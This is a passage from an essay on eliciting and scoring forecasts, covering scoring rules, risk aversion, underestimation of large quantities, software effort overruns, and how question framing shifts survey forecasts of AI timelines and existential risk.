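By reporting 74% instead of 80%, she gives up 36 cents on average and gains 9 euros in the bad case. To see when she would accept that trade, let u(w) be the value she places on a payment of w euros, p her belief, w₁ the payment if the event happens and w₀ the payment if it does not. Setting the derivative of her expected value to zero gives

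r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)] · [u′(w₁)/u′(w₀)].

If each extra euro is worth the same to her, the last fraction is 1 and her best report is her belief. If she is risk-averse, an extra euro is worth less to her when she already has more. For any report above 50%, w₁ is larger than w₀, so the fraction is below 1 and her best report is closer to 50% than her belief is. With u(w) = √w, her best report is 74%.

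Risk aversion also pushes estimates of quantities from the mean towards the long tail. Suppose the client pays her 1,500 euros minus the squared error in weeks. With the same square-root values, her best report is about 27 weeks instead of the mean, 24, because the higher number reduces her loss if the repair takes 58. Peterson and Miller's subjects gave estimates on the other side of the mean, so risk aversion is unlikely to explain their results.

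Paying in lottery tickets is meant to remove the distortion. The engineer's score now sets her chance of winning a fixed prize. The experimenter draws a random number, and she wins if her score exceeds it. The table's payments of 96 and 36 euros become 96% and 36% chances of winning, and reporting 80% gives her an 84% chance overall. She can only win the prize or get nothing, so she should want the highest overall chance of winning, however much she dislikes risk. Economists call this a *binarized* scoring rule.

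*Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions* (Eyting and Schmidt, 2020) traces the idea of paying people in lottery tickets to a 1961 paper by Smith. It describes the evidence as mixed on whether people paid this way behave as if they were indifferent to risk. Two studies from the 1990s found evidence against this, and several more recent ones found evidence for it. Because a chance of winning cannot be negative, the experimenter also has to cap the penalty for large errors.

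### When people know the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that explaining the binarized rule made people less honest, although the explanation should do no harm if the rule works as intended. In the working paper, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), more than 40% of reports were false when participants had clear information about the incentives, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Truth-telling was most common when the experimenters withheld the quantitative details. Attempts to correct the participants' misunderstanding helped somewhat, but releasing the information slowly reduced truth-telling.

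The false reports were too close to the centre. Risk aversion would produce the same pattern under a cash payment, but paying in lottery tickets is supposed to rule that out, and the working paper attributes the false reports to a biased perception of the incentives. The table suggests how such a mistake could arise. Moving from 80% to 70% raises the engineer's chance of winning by 15 points in the bad case and lowers it by only 5 in the good one. The good case is four times as likely, so the move lowers her overall chance, but it can look attractive if she overlooks this. The loss is also small. A false report lowers the overall chance of winning by (r − p)², so being 10 points off lowers it by one percentage point, which is worth 10 cents if the prize is 10 euros.

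Each possible report gives a participant a pair of winning probabilities, one for each outcome. In a second test, Danz and colleagues had participants choose directly among these pairs instead of reporting a belief. Most did not choose the pair that is best in theory. People who don't choose the best pair when they can see it are unlikely to reach it by stating their beliefs.

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalyse the data from the original sessions in their replication report on the 2022 paper. A reanalysis can check the calculations and try other statistical models, but it can't show whether new participants would do the same. Conference slides by Sun (2022), *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, provide some evidence from a different rule, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. A person states the probability of an event, and the experimenter then draws a random chance of winning.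 If the draw is higher than her stated probability, she plays a lottery with that chance. Otherwise she wins if the event happens. Honesty is optimal because it always leaves her with the better of the two bets. Sun also found that false reports increased when participants learned the incentives. Participants spent the same time on the tasks either way, and Sun attributes the increase to misunderstanding.

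Danz and colleagues review such experiments in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024) and conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful answers. These results concern probabilities, and it is less clear how far they apply to estimates of quantities. They are still a warning for a client who plans to announce her scoring function and let the forecaster work out which number to report.

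### A prize for first place

The contest between two engineers with the same belief rewarded a small misreport. With more rivals, a single prize can reward extreme misreports. Suppose a hundred forecasters agree that each of 20 independent events has an 80% chance of happening, and the one with the best average Brier score wins a prize. If they all report 80%, they tie, and a random draw gives each a 1% chance of the prize.

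One of them now reports 100% for every event. Her expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.20 per event. But if 19 or 20 of the events happen, which has a probability of about 7%, she beats everybody else outright. If 18 happen, she ties with them. Reporting more certainty than she has makes her at least seven times as likely to win.

This works because a contest with a single prize treats second place and last place alike. A forecaster loses nothing by doing very badly, so she gains from any report that makes her score more variable and sets it apart from her rivals' scores. The same applies to estimates of a quantity. If ten engineers share the five-value belief and nine of them report 24 weeks, the tenth has a one-in-ten chance if she agrees with them and a one-in-five chance if she says 58. (A report of 23 would do better still, until the others think of it.)

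More questions reduce the problem, because luck averages out. With a thousand events instead of 20, the forecaster who always says 100% would almost never win. An organiser can also pay everyone according to their scores, which removes the reward for beating other people but makes reports depend again on how each person feels about risk.

### Several estimates under unequal penalties

Eyting and Schmidt's method pays in lottery tickets but asks for ordinary estimates instead of probabilities. It works because unequal penalties make a quantile the optimal report. Each person gives three estimates of the same quantity. For the first, the penalty for overestimating is three times the penalty for underestimating. For the second, the penalties are equal, and for the third, the penalty for underestimating is three times the penalty for overestimating. The best answers are the 25th, 50th and 75th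 percentiles, which for the engineer are 12, 16 and 24 weeks. The gap between her first and third answers shows how unsure she is.

For each estimate, the experimenter subtracts the penalty from an endowment of points. The points become chances of winning, so a negative total counts as zero. If the endowment is too small, this floor distorts the answers. Suppose the engineer starts with 5 points and loses one for each week her estimate is off. She gets nothing for any miss of 5 weeks or more, so her best report moves from the median to 12 weeks, close to the cluster of short durations. Eyting and Schmidt's simulations suggest an endowment that covers a miss at least as large as the distance between the person's 25th and 75th percentiles. The experimenter has to guess that distance in advance.

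They also simulated what would happen if the points were paid out in cash. Risk-averse people would then spread their three estimates too widely to protect themselves against the largest misses. The middle estimate would also move if the belief was skewed.

In a laboratory in Frankfurt, Eyting and Schmidt compared the method with the usual one, which asks for the probabilities of fixed intervals. In the main comparison, 282 students estimated the total of ten dice, the number of dots on a screen, a random number below 100, the number on a ball from an urn, and a past temperature in Frankfurt. They then received a weak or a strong hint and answered again. Finally, each student could pay a stated number of credits to receive the unknown quantity in credits. Her choice showed whether she acted as if her reported beliefs were true.

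Neither method was better on every measure. The three estimates took less time, and students found them less difficult. They also agreed better with the later decision to buy and were more accurate when students had received different information. The interval thresholds seemed to act as anchors. In a separate experiment, moving the thresholds or changing the width of the intervals strongly affected the mean and spread of the reported distributions.

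An earlier version of the paper (2019) also reports that the interval method produced distributions that were too narrow, while the three estimates showed no sign of this. But the estimates were biased in some tasks, and students without useful information were more accurate with intervals. The thresholds divided the possible values into four equal parts, so uninformed students may have inferred from them roughly where the answer could be.

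Some students may have ignored the exact penalties and just given a low, a middle and a high guess. A client would still learn more from these than from a single number, but she could not assume that the outer two were the 25th and 75th percentiles. She could check whether about half of the outcomes fell between them over many questions.

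## The tendency to underestimate large quantities

Decades of psychology experiments leave little doubt that people's estimates of large quantities tend to be too low, in tasks that range from judging the number of dots on a page to judging the populations of cities. Psychologists have mostly attributed this to how people perceive or think about numbers. But a person with sound beliefs will also usually give too low an estimate if she reports the most likely value of a right-skewed quantity. Few of the experiments can distinguish a belief that is too low from a low report of a sound belief.

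### Cities, marbles and stars

In *Crowd control*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) asked 216 German students 36 questions with large answers. Some tested general knowledge, such as the population of greater Tokyo (38 million) or the number of stars in the Milky Way (235 billion). For others, the students saw a picture for six seconds and estimated how many marbles, matches or animals were in it. The smallest correct answer was 100.

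When the median logarithm of the students' answers to each question was plotted against the logarithm of the truth, the points lay close to a straight line. The slope was 0.88 for 18 questions reused from an earlier study and 0.91 for 18 new ones. In the earlier study, which had 98 questions, it was also 0.91. With a slope of 1, the ratio of the typical answer to the truth would be the same at every size, but with a slope below 1 it falls as the quantity grows.

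If the slope is 0.9 and the line passes through zero, the median estimate of a quantity T is T to the power 0.9:

| True value | Median estimate | Share of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 1 million | 250,000 | 25% |
| 38 million | 6.6 million | 17% |
| 235 billion | 17 billion | 7% |

Each time the true value grows a thousandfold, the estimate's share of it halves. Jayles and colleagues also assumed a line through zero when they used the slope to correct estimates, and their corrected values seemed slightly too high. The real shortfalls may therefore be a little smaller than those in the table.

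The students received course credits and between 3 and 5 euros. Their pay depended on how many orders of magnitude they were above or below the truth on a typical question. Students whose typical error was less than a factor of about 2.5 got 5 euros, those between 2.5 and 3.2 got 4, and everyone else got 3. The researchers based these bands on their earlier study, where about half the participants would have fallen in the lowest band.

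This amounts to scoring the log ratio, so a student with a lognormal belief would do best by reporting its median. Unlike scoring by proportional error, the payment gave her no incentive to report a number below the median.

The experiment mainly aimed to correct the shortfall. The students sat in groups of twelve, and after answering each question they saw between 1 and 11 of the other answers and could revise their own. Sometimes the researchers divided the group's median log estimate by 0.9 and showed the answers closest to the result. This moved the group's median substantially closer to the truth than showing randomly chosen answers did. Dividing every student's log estimate by 0.9, without showing any answers, corrected the group's median about as well but made individual students less accurate. This is to be expected, because the division also raises estimates that were already too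 high.

### Objects in jars

Kao, Berdahl and colleagues (2018), in *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds*, ran the classic jellybean contest on 812 people in Princeton and Santa Fe. Each person saw one jar and guessed how many objects it held, and the closest guess for each jar won a prize. The guesses for each jar roughly followed a lognormal distribution. For a jar of J objects, the logarithms of the guesses had

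mean μ = 0.87·ln J + 0.68 and standard deviation σ = 0.16·ln J − 0.30.

This σ measures how much people disagree with one another, and it says nothing directly about how unsure any one of them is. The fitted lines imply these typical results:

| Objects in the jar | People | Median guess | Mean guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 36 | 63 | 67 |
| 139 | 51 | 144 | 163 |
| 659 | 602 | 560 | 730 |
| 5,897 | 69 | 3,800 | 6,800 |
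| 27,852 | 54 | 14,500 | 35,600 |

The median of the actual guesses was too low for four of the five jars, while the mean was too high for four of the five. Most people guessed low, but a few guessed high enough to pull the mean above the true value. The claim that people underestimate large numbers therefore applies to the typical person's guess, not to the average of all guesses.

Kao and colleagues used the two lines to correct the crowd's answer. Substituting them into the formula for a lognormal mean gives, with L for ln J,

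ln(mean guess) = 0.0128·L² + 0.822·L + 0.725.

Given the mean guess, the organiser solves this quadratic for L. Converting L back from logs gives the *corrected mean*. If a crowd's guesses average 10,000, the corrected mean is about 8,500. The corrected median uses only the μ line, and for a median guess of 10,000 it is about 18,000.

In simulated crowds, the corrected measures and a related method that uses the full set of guesses each beat the usual ways of averaging in 58% to 78% of comparisons. The simulations drew their guesses from the same fitted lines, which favours the corrections. When Kao and colleagues resampled the real guesses instead, the corrected mean beat only three of the five usual measures. The corrections also required about 200 guesses about jars with known contents before they were worth using. Correcting estimates of project costs would require a similar record for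 projects, because the lines fitted to jars may not apply to them.

### Growth that compounds

Some of the largest underestimates are of quantities that grow by a constant percentage. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of exponential growth*, showed people the start of a series that grew this way, in numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. If a pollution index reads 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, for example, it is multiplying by about 2.7 a year and would reach about 22,000 after another five years. With series like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of the answers to be less than a tenth of the correct value.

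Wagenaar and Sagaria described the answers with two numbers, an exponent that sets how fast the series grows and a factor that scales the result. People underestimate the exponent and partly compensate by scaling the result up. Even a small underestimate of the exponent makes the prediction far too low. Someone who takes a fifth off it expects the index to multiply by about 2.2 a year and predicts about 8,100, or 37% of the right answer. Someone who adds the latest annual increase, 93, five more times gets 613.

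Explaining exponential growth to the subjects did not improve their answers, and neither did everyday experience with growing quantities. In 1978 Wagenaar and Timmers reported that giving people more data points did not help either. Instructions have worked better in at least one later case. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports that Americans in March 2020 perceived the spread of the virus as roughly linear, and that telling them to avoid this mistake raised their estimates.

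In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) link people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth to their underestimation of both the future value of an investment and the interest rate on a loan. Households that were more prone to this bias borrowed more and saved less.

The low answers in these experiments are mostly errors of belief, and are unlikely to be low summaries of sound beliefs. If a person's belief is lognormal, the report that minimizes expected proportional error is a tenth of the median only when σ is about 1.5, which gives an 80% range from a seventh of the median to seven times it. Anyone that unsure how a regular series continues has not grasped the rule behind it. Forecasts of real epidemics or markets are harder to judge, because real growth usually slows at some point and a forecaster may be right to expect that.

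### Compressed numbers

A common explanation for low guesses about dots and jars is that people perceive number on a compressed scale. Psychologists often describe this with a power law, in which the perceived number is C·(actual number)^B with B below 1. Doubling the number of dots then less than doubles the perceived number. A slope of 0.9 on a log-log plot corresponds to B = 0.9.

Compression alone doesn't explain low answers, though. If 300 dots always produced the same impression, people could learn to call that impression "300". They must also lack practice in attaching the right numbers to what they see, which is plausible because hardly anyone finds out how many dots or jellybeans there were.

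Chesney and Matthews (2018), in *Task Constraints Affect Mapping From Approximate Number System Estimates to Symbolic Numbers*, tested the perceptual account by asking about the same dots in three ways. They showed 31 American undergraduates arrays of 20 to 300 dots for 1.5 seconds each. In one task, the students typed how many dots they had seen. In another, they marked the number's place on a line with one dot at its left end and 300 at its right. In the third, they saw two arrays and gave the ratio between them.

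The typed answers were far too low for the larger arrays. The median answers lay close to a line that gives 20 for an array of 20 dots, 46 for 100 and 112 for 300. A power law with B = 0.76 fitted equally well. The ratios were much more accurate, with a B of 0.90. If perception alone had caused the compression, the ratios should have been compressed about as much as the typed answers. Much of the error therefore seems to come from converting an impression into a number. Chesney and Matthews suggest that the students took 100 as a natural "large number", assumed the fullest array had about that many dots and scaled their other answers to match. They acknowledge that this is a guess, but it fits the top answers of around 100.

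General knowledge is harder for the perceptual account to explain, because nobody has seen 38 million people or 235 billion stars at once. Yet in Jayles and colleagues' data the slope was 0.90 for general knowledge and 0.93 for pictures. People would have to compress large quantities when they think about them, as well as when they see them. Thinking in orders of magnitude, as Jayles and colleagues hold that people do for large values, would not by itself compress estimates, since someone who correctly thinks "six zeros" will say a million.

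### A pull towards middling values

People who are unsure about a quantity may also move their answer towards a value that seems typical. In logs, a simple version is

ln(estimate) = w·ln(truth) + (1 − w)·ln(typical value),

where w is the weight they give to what they have seen or remember. This is a sensible thing to do when one's impressions are unreliable. If a jar looks as if it holds 20,000 sweets and jars rarely hold more than a few thousand, the impression is probably too high, and a lower guess will be closer on average. The habit produces low estimates of large quantities and high estimates of small ones, which balance out over everything a person has to estimate. Researchers who ask mainly about large quantities would see only the low ones.

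Small numbers can help distinguish a pull towards the middle from compression with no recalibration, because only the pull predicts that people will overestimate them. Kao's μ line meets the truth at about 190 objects. If a pull towards the middle explains the guesses, 190 would be the typical number in a jar, which is reasonable, and people should overestimate anything smaller. But the median guess was too low for four of the five jars, so it must have been too low for at least one of the two small jars. The test is weak, because only 36 and 51 people guessed those. For Jayles and colleagues' questions, a line through zero would imply a typical value of 1, which makes no sense. If a pull towards the middle explains those answers, the line must be higher and must meet the truth somewhere, but none of the questions has an answer below 100, so they provide little evidence of where.

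In the number-line task, all 15 median placements were too high for arrays of 100 dots or fewer, and 20 out of 21 were too low for arrays of 200 or more. However, a line with two ends encourages this pattern. A student can't place an array of 20 dots much too low, because there is hardly any room to its left, and she can't place an array of 300 too high at all. When the same students typed their answers, the overestimates almost disappeared. Similarly, in an older experiment that Jayles and colleagues describe, people underestimated the number of dots on every sheet they saw, from the one with 36 to the one with 1,010.

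A pull towards the middle probably explains much of the underestimation when the possible answers have visible limits, and less of it when people can name any number.

### A low report of a sound belief

Perhaps the typical person's belief is right, and only her report is low. Suppose the median of a student's lognormal belief is the true value T, and she reports the number that minimises her expected proportional error, which is exp(−σ²) times that median. For her to say T to the power 0.9, her uncertainty has to satisfy

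σ² = 0.1·ln T.

For a true value of 1,000, σ must be about 0.83, giving an 80% range from about 345 to 2,900. For a million, σ must be about 1.18, giving a range from about 220,000 to 4.5 million. Ranges this wide are quite believable for a student trying to recall the number of car thefts in Germany in 2016. The size of the shortfall therefore doesn't rule out this explanation. Neither does its growth with T, since people are plausibly less sure about larger quantities.

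Nobody paid these students by proportional error, so they would have had to apply that penalty themselves. They could also have reached the same number by reporting the most likely value, as most of Kröger and Pierrot's participants did when they knew the distribution. But if people think in orders of magnitude, as Jayles and colleagues believe, the most likely value on a logarithmic scale is the median, and reporting it causes no shortfall.

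The jar guesses fit this explanation less well. To produce the typical guess of 3,800 for the jar of 5,897 objects, people would need a σ of about 0.67. But the logs of their guesses for that jar had a standard deviation of 1.09. Anyone who knew how unreliable such guesses are should have been at least that unsure, and minimising proportional error would then have lowered her guess to about 1,800. Either people were overconfident or they lowered their guesses less than minimising proportional error requires. The explanation also cannot account for guesses above the truth for small jars, if there really are any, because minimising proportional error only lowers the report.

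One finding mildly supports this explanation. When students in Jayles and colleagues' study saw other people's answers, they gave more weight to answers above their own than to answers below. Kao and colleagues found the same when they told 602 people an average of earlier guesses, which was set between half and twice each person's own guess. These averages were invented, so greater accuracy did not make the higher ones more credible. A person whose report is below the middle of her belief should behave this way, because a number above her report is closer to what she thinks. But so should a person who has merely noticed that she tends to guess low.

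### What would decide between them

To find out which explanation is right, researchers need each person's own distribution alongside her single estimate. For example, they could ask for one number first and then for her 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, perhaps using Eyting and Schmidt's unequal penalties. Two people who both say 500 when the truth is 1,000 would then look very different, even if both have a σ of 0.83:

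| | Single estimate | Median of her belief | Middle half of her belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound belief, low summary | 500 | 1,000 | 570 to 1,750 |
| Belief too low, median reported | 500 | 500 | 285 to 875 |

If the underestimation comes from which summary of their beliefs people report, then over many questions about large quantities the truth should lie above their own medians about half the time. If it comes from compression, the truth should lie above them much more often.

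If people underestimate because of the summary of their beliefs they choose to report, the gap between a person's estimate and her own median should also widen with her uncertainty. Among people whose median is 1,000, someone with a σ of 0.4 should say about 850 and someone with a σ of 1.2 about 240. If the cause is instead an error in their beliefs, there is no reason to expect any gap.

Compression and a pull towards the middle both make the belief itself too low, so asking for percentiles would not distinguish them. To do so, researchers would need more questions with small answers, and no visible limits on the response. They could also vary how reliable the evidence is by showing a picture for one second or for ten. A longer look should weaken the pull towards a typical value but have little effect on a fixed compression of the scale.

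A mixture is quite possible. Someone whose belief centres on 700 could also report 500 by giving a low summary of that belief.

### Software projects that overrun

Software effort shows how a correct belief and an honest report can produce what looks like chronic optimism. Suppose a programmer is *well calibrated*, meaning that over many projects half the outcomes fall below her medians, three-quarters below her 75th percentiles, and so on. Her belief about each project is lognormal with σ = 0.5. For a project with a median of 1,000 hours, she sees an 80% chance that it will take between about 530 and 1,900. Her record depends on which number she gives:

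| She reports | Estimate (hours) | Average effort above the estimate | Projects that overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most likely effort | 780 | 45% | 69% |
| The median | 1,000 | 13% | 50% |
| The mean | 1,130 | 0% | 40% |

A manager who compared her estimates with the average effort would call her seriously optimistic in the first case and mildly optimistic in the second, even though she made no mistake about the work in either.

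Real software projects overrun by amounts in this range. In *A review of surveys on software effort estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen (2003) found that 60% to 80% of projects exceeded their estimated effort or schedule, and that overruns averaged 30% to 40%. That average is well below the 89% in a widely quoted report by the Standish Group, a consultancy.

Well-calibrated programmers who reported the most likely effort would produce both survey figures if their σ were between about 0.42 and 0.47. Their average overrun would be 30% to 40%, and about two-thirds of their projects would overrun. If they reported medians instead, only half their projects would overrun, which does not fit the survey. Programmers who reported medians would fit if their beliefs were 16% too low. With σ = 0.5, their average overrun would be 35%, and 64% of their projects would overrun. The survey figures are therefore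 not enough to distinguish these two groups. They also include overruns with other causes, such as a client adding requirements after the estimate, or a contract going to the lowest bidder, who is often the one who underestimated most.

Jørgensen and colleagues' advice to match the measure to the type of estimate applies to bias as well as accuracy. As Dimitriadis and colleagues did, the manager can test estimates of the mean by checking whether the errors average zero, and estimates of the median by checking whether overruns and underruns are equally common. For estimates of the most likely effort, if beliefs are lognormal, she can weight each project by its estimate divided by its actual effort, then compare the total weight of the overruns with that of the underruns. For example, a project that took twice its estimate has a weight of 0.5.

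When the programmer honestly reports the most likely effort, overruns and underruns carry equal weight on this test, even though 69% of the projects overrun. If the programmer's beliefs were 16% too low, overruns would carry about 64% of the weight, and the manager would have found a real error in those beliefs.

Choosing the right test for a programmer's estimate requires knowing what kind of number the programmer gave. *Software effort estimation terminology* (Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold, 2006) reviewed textbooks and research papers and found that they often use "effort estimate" without making clear what it means.

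## How the form of the question changes the answer

A programmer asked for an "effort estimate" has to guess which number the manager wants. Questions that ask for a probability or a date are less ambiguous, but changes of wording that should make no difference can still change the answers greatly. Some extreme cases come from surveys about artificial intelligence, perhaps because few people have a settled number in mind for such unfamiliar events.

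### A percentage or "1 in X"

*Forecasting Existential Risks*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its 2022 tournament about threats to human survival, also describes a survey of 912 college graduates. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to express the probability as a "1-in-X chance", after showing them ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answer was 1 in 15 million.

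The first answer is 750,000 times as large as the second. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites this gap to show how strongly a question's presentation can bias responses. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 2% and 1 in 30 million.

The institute changed both the format and the examples at once, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The examples may have caused most of the difference. A person who has just read about lightning and presidents might look for the example that feels about as unlikely as extinction and answer with a similar number, and the median was close to the newborn's chance of becoming president. To separate the two causes, the institute could give some people the rare examples as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and give others only common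 examples in the "1 in X" format, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

The format probably matters too. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a "5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20 people", although the two are equal. Someone who wants to express a certain level of worry would then choose a lower probability in the "1 in X" format, which matches the direction of the gap in the survey. Percentages are also awkward for tiny probabilities. Typing 1 in 15 million as a percentage requires five zeros after the decimal point, and many people would rather type 1.

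The format might also change how a person summarizes her belief. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the chance of extinction is 10% and that it is 1 in 10 million. Her overall probability is the average of the two, just over 5%. If "1 in X" makes her think in powers of ten, she may instead report the midpoint on that scale, 1 in 10,000. This mistake would lower her answer by a factor of 500. It could explain part of the gap, but not all of it.

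The tournament's participants never answered in the second format. The experts put extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters, people with very good records on earlier forecasting questions, put it at 1%. In a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, guessed that the effect would be smaller for both groups, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect half as large in orders of magnitude would turn the experts' 6% into about 1 in 14,000.

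Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). He still thinks the numbers are worth recording and comparing with one another. The comparison is more reliable than the numbers themselves, provided that the format affects both groups about equally.

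### Typing a number or marking a scale

Format also affects estimates of ordinary quantities. Honda, Kagawa and Shirasuna (2022), in *On the round number bias and wisdom of crowds*, ran two experiments with 1,805 people in Japan. In one, participants estimated the number of dots, from 0 to 1,000, in pictures shown for five seconds each. In the other, they answered general knowledge questions, such as the height of Mont Blanc. One group typed its answers, and six others marked theirs on scales of different designs.

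People who typed their answers gave round numbers, such as multiples of 100 for the dots, on about half of the questions. People who used a scale rarely did, whichever design they had.

Rounding does the most harm when only a few people answer. One picture had 183 dots. If one person thinks there are 160 and another thinks there are 190, their average is 175, which is 8 too low. If both round to 200, the average is 17 too high. In a large crowd, some people will round up and others down, so more of these errors cancel. In Honda and colleagues' simulations, round numbers reduced the accuracy of the average, particularly in small groups.

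A scale has its own drawbacks. Honda and colleagues cite earlier findings that people prefer the middle of a scale and are drawn to its tick marks. A scale also needs two ends, which are easy to choose for a picture that can hold at most 1,000 dots but hard to choose for a date. Ending a scale for the arrival of some technology at 2100 gives respondents a hint about which dates are sensible.

### A date or a probability

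The research group AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which asked AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 when machines would reach various milestones. Half the respondents got *fixed-probability* questions, which ask how many years it will take until a milestone is 10%, 50% or 90% likely. The other half got *fixed-year* questions, which ask how likely a milestone is within a given period, such as 10, 20 or 40 years.

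*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw 2023 survey answers for the milestone at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Fixed-probability question | Median answer | Fixed-year question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until 10% likely | 5 | Chance within 10 years | 10% |
| Years until 50% likely | 20 | Chance within 20 years | 30% |
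| Years until 90% likely | 50 | Chance within 40 years | 50% |

Researchers who were asked to name a date reached even odds at 20 years, while those who were asked to name a probability reached even odds at 40 years.

We can compare the two columns directly. If half of a group thinks the milestone will be at least 50% likely within 20 years, they must also give 20 years or fewer as the time until it is 50% likely. Two groups with the same spread of beliefs would therefore have medians on the same curve. These two groups do not, since the median at 20 years is 50% for one and 30% for the other.

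The same thing happened with single occupations. In the fixed-year group, the median estimate of the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 was 50%. In the fixed-probability group, 85% of respondents thought the chance would reach 50% by 2043.

The effect was already present in the survey's first round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports that round, calls the two forms logically equivalent but found that respondents did not treat them as equivalent in any of the forecasting questions or in the pilot studies. The researchers therefore averaged the two forms. In the table, that would turn 50% and 30% at 20 years into 40%. The average is closest to what respondents believe if the two forms distort the answers equally in opposite directions, but nobody has shown that they do.

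It isn't clear why naming a date produces earlier forecasts. One possibility is that the fixed-probability question only makes sense if the milestone will eventually become 90% likely. A researcher who gives it only a 60% chance of ever happening cannot answer honestly and may invent a date, though she can answer every fixed-year question. Another possibility is that the years in a fixed-year question suggest a time span, so someone without a firm view spreads her probability over those years.

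Small details of the instructions could affect answers too. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, also gave each respondent one of the two forms. In its fixed-date instructions, an answer of 0% means that the event certainly "will never occur". But a person who is sure that the event will happen in 2080, and not before, should answer 0% for every earlier date. If she takes the instructions literally, she may give those dates a few per cent to avoid saying "never".

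The medians in the table are also all round numbers, so a modest change of opinion between two rounds of the survey could leave a median unchanged or move it by ten years.

### All tasks or all occupations

The survey describes the automation of human work in two ways. *High-level machine intelligence* is the milestone about tasks in the table above. *Full automation of labour* is the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

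Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, put the researchers' 2023 medians at 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years, down from 104 years in 2022. For comparison, they say that the framing of a question about a single definition can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. In the unprocessed answers, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for all tasks and 2% for all occupations.

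This seems backwards. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second milestone cannot come later than the first. One of the researchers behind the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the equation of tasks with occupations "reasonably disputed". A nurse's job might be more than a list of duties, because somebody has to decide what to do next and answer for the result. But the definition covers every task, and deciding what to do next looks like a task too.

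Respondents may also have answered a different question from the one they were asked. The report by Sarma and colleagues, drafted mostly by language models and then checked and revised by human researchers, describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, whereas the definition requires only that the machines *could* be built. A busy respondent could easily make the same mistake, since "full automation of labour" sounds like a change in the economy.

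Adamczewski found that the tasks result has been reported far more widely than the occupations result, so most readers have seen only the earlier date. He prefers to combine the two results and says he is moderately confident that this is an improvement. The combined number is harder to quote selectively, but it averages over what is probably an inconsistency in respondents' own beliefs.

### Three scenarios for 2030

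The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly asks various kinds of experts for forecasts about AI. One question in its first survey describes three scenarios for the end of 2030, called "slow progress", "moderate progress" and "rapid progress". Under slow progress, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, resolve most customer complaints, and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes. Under rapid progress, it writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days and weeks.

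Panelists forecast what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. Their average forecasts were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects that the survey's lowest option already assumes a lot of progress, and that no scenario has AI stagnating or making only modest gains. Calling that much progress "slow" could make anything less seem outlandish, and so raise respondents' estimates.

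One of the researchers behind the panel, replying in a personal capacity, said that because the question asks for the best match, "slow progress" also covers any world with less progress than it describes, and that the panelists are sophisticated enough to see that. The researcher argued that adding scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other questions in it cover a wider range. Some people, the researcher said, had even complained that AI could already do everything in the slow scenario.

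The critic answered that sophistication does not protect people from anchoring, and that nobody can measure the bias from a single version of a question. The second point seems right to me in substance and easy to act on. Half of the panel could get a fourth scenario in which little has changed since 2025.

If the labels don't affect answers, the new option should take its share almost entirely from the 28% for slow progress. If the share for moderate progress also falls, the original labels were biasing answers upwards. The panel's researcher said the panel was testing the effects of framing and would publish the tests.

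A separate dispute concerned what the percentages mean. The institute had presented the 23% as the probability of rapid progress, but panelists could give that answer for different reasons. One might see a 23% chance that AI will be so advanced that the whole panel picks "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. Another might be sure that progress will look mixed and that 23% of the panel will pick "rapid", which leaves no chance of a majority picking it.

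The critic compared this with asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who gives an eruption a 49% chance would answer 0%, and someone who gives it a 51% chance would answer 100%, if they report the median of their belief about the percentage. If they report the mean, they would answer 49% and 51%. The panel's question did not specify which to report. Even a mean gives only the probability that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". That equals the probability of rapid progress only if the panel will be unanimous and right.

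The panel's researcher defended the design because it lets the institute reward accurate forecasts about something no official statistic will ever settle. By December 2025, however, the institute had reworded its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

### If it happens at all

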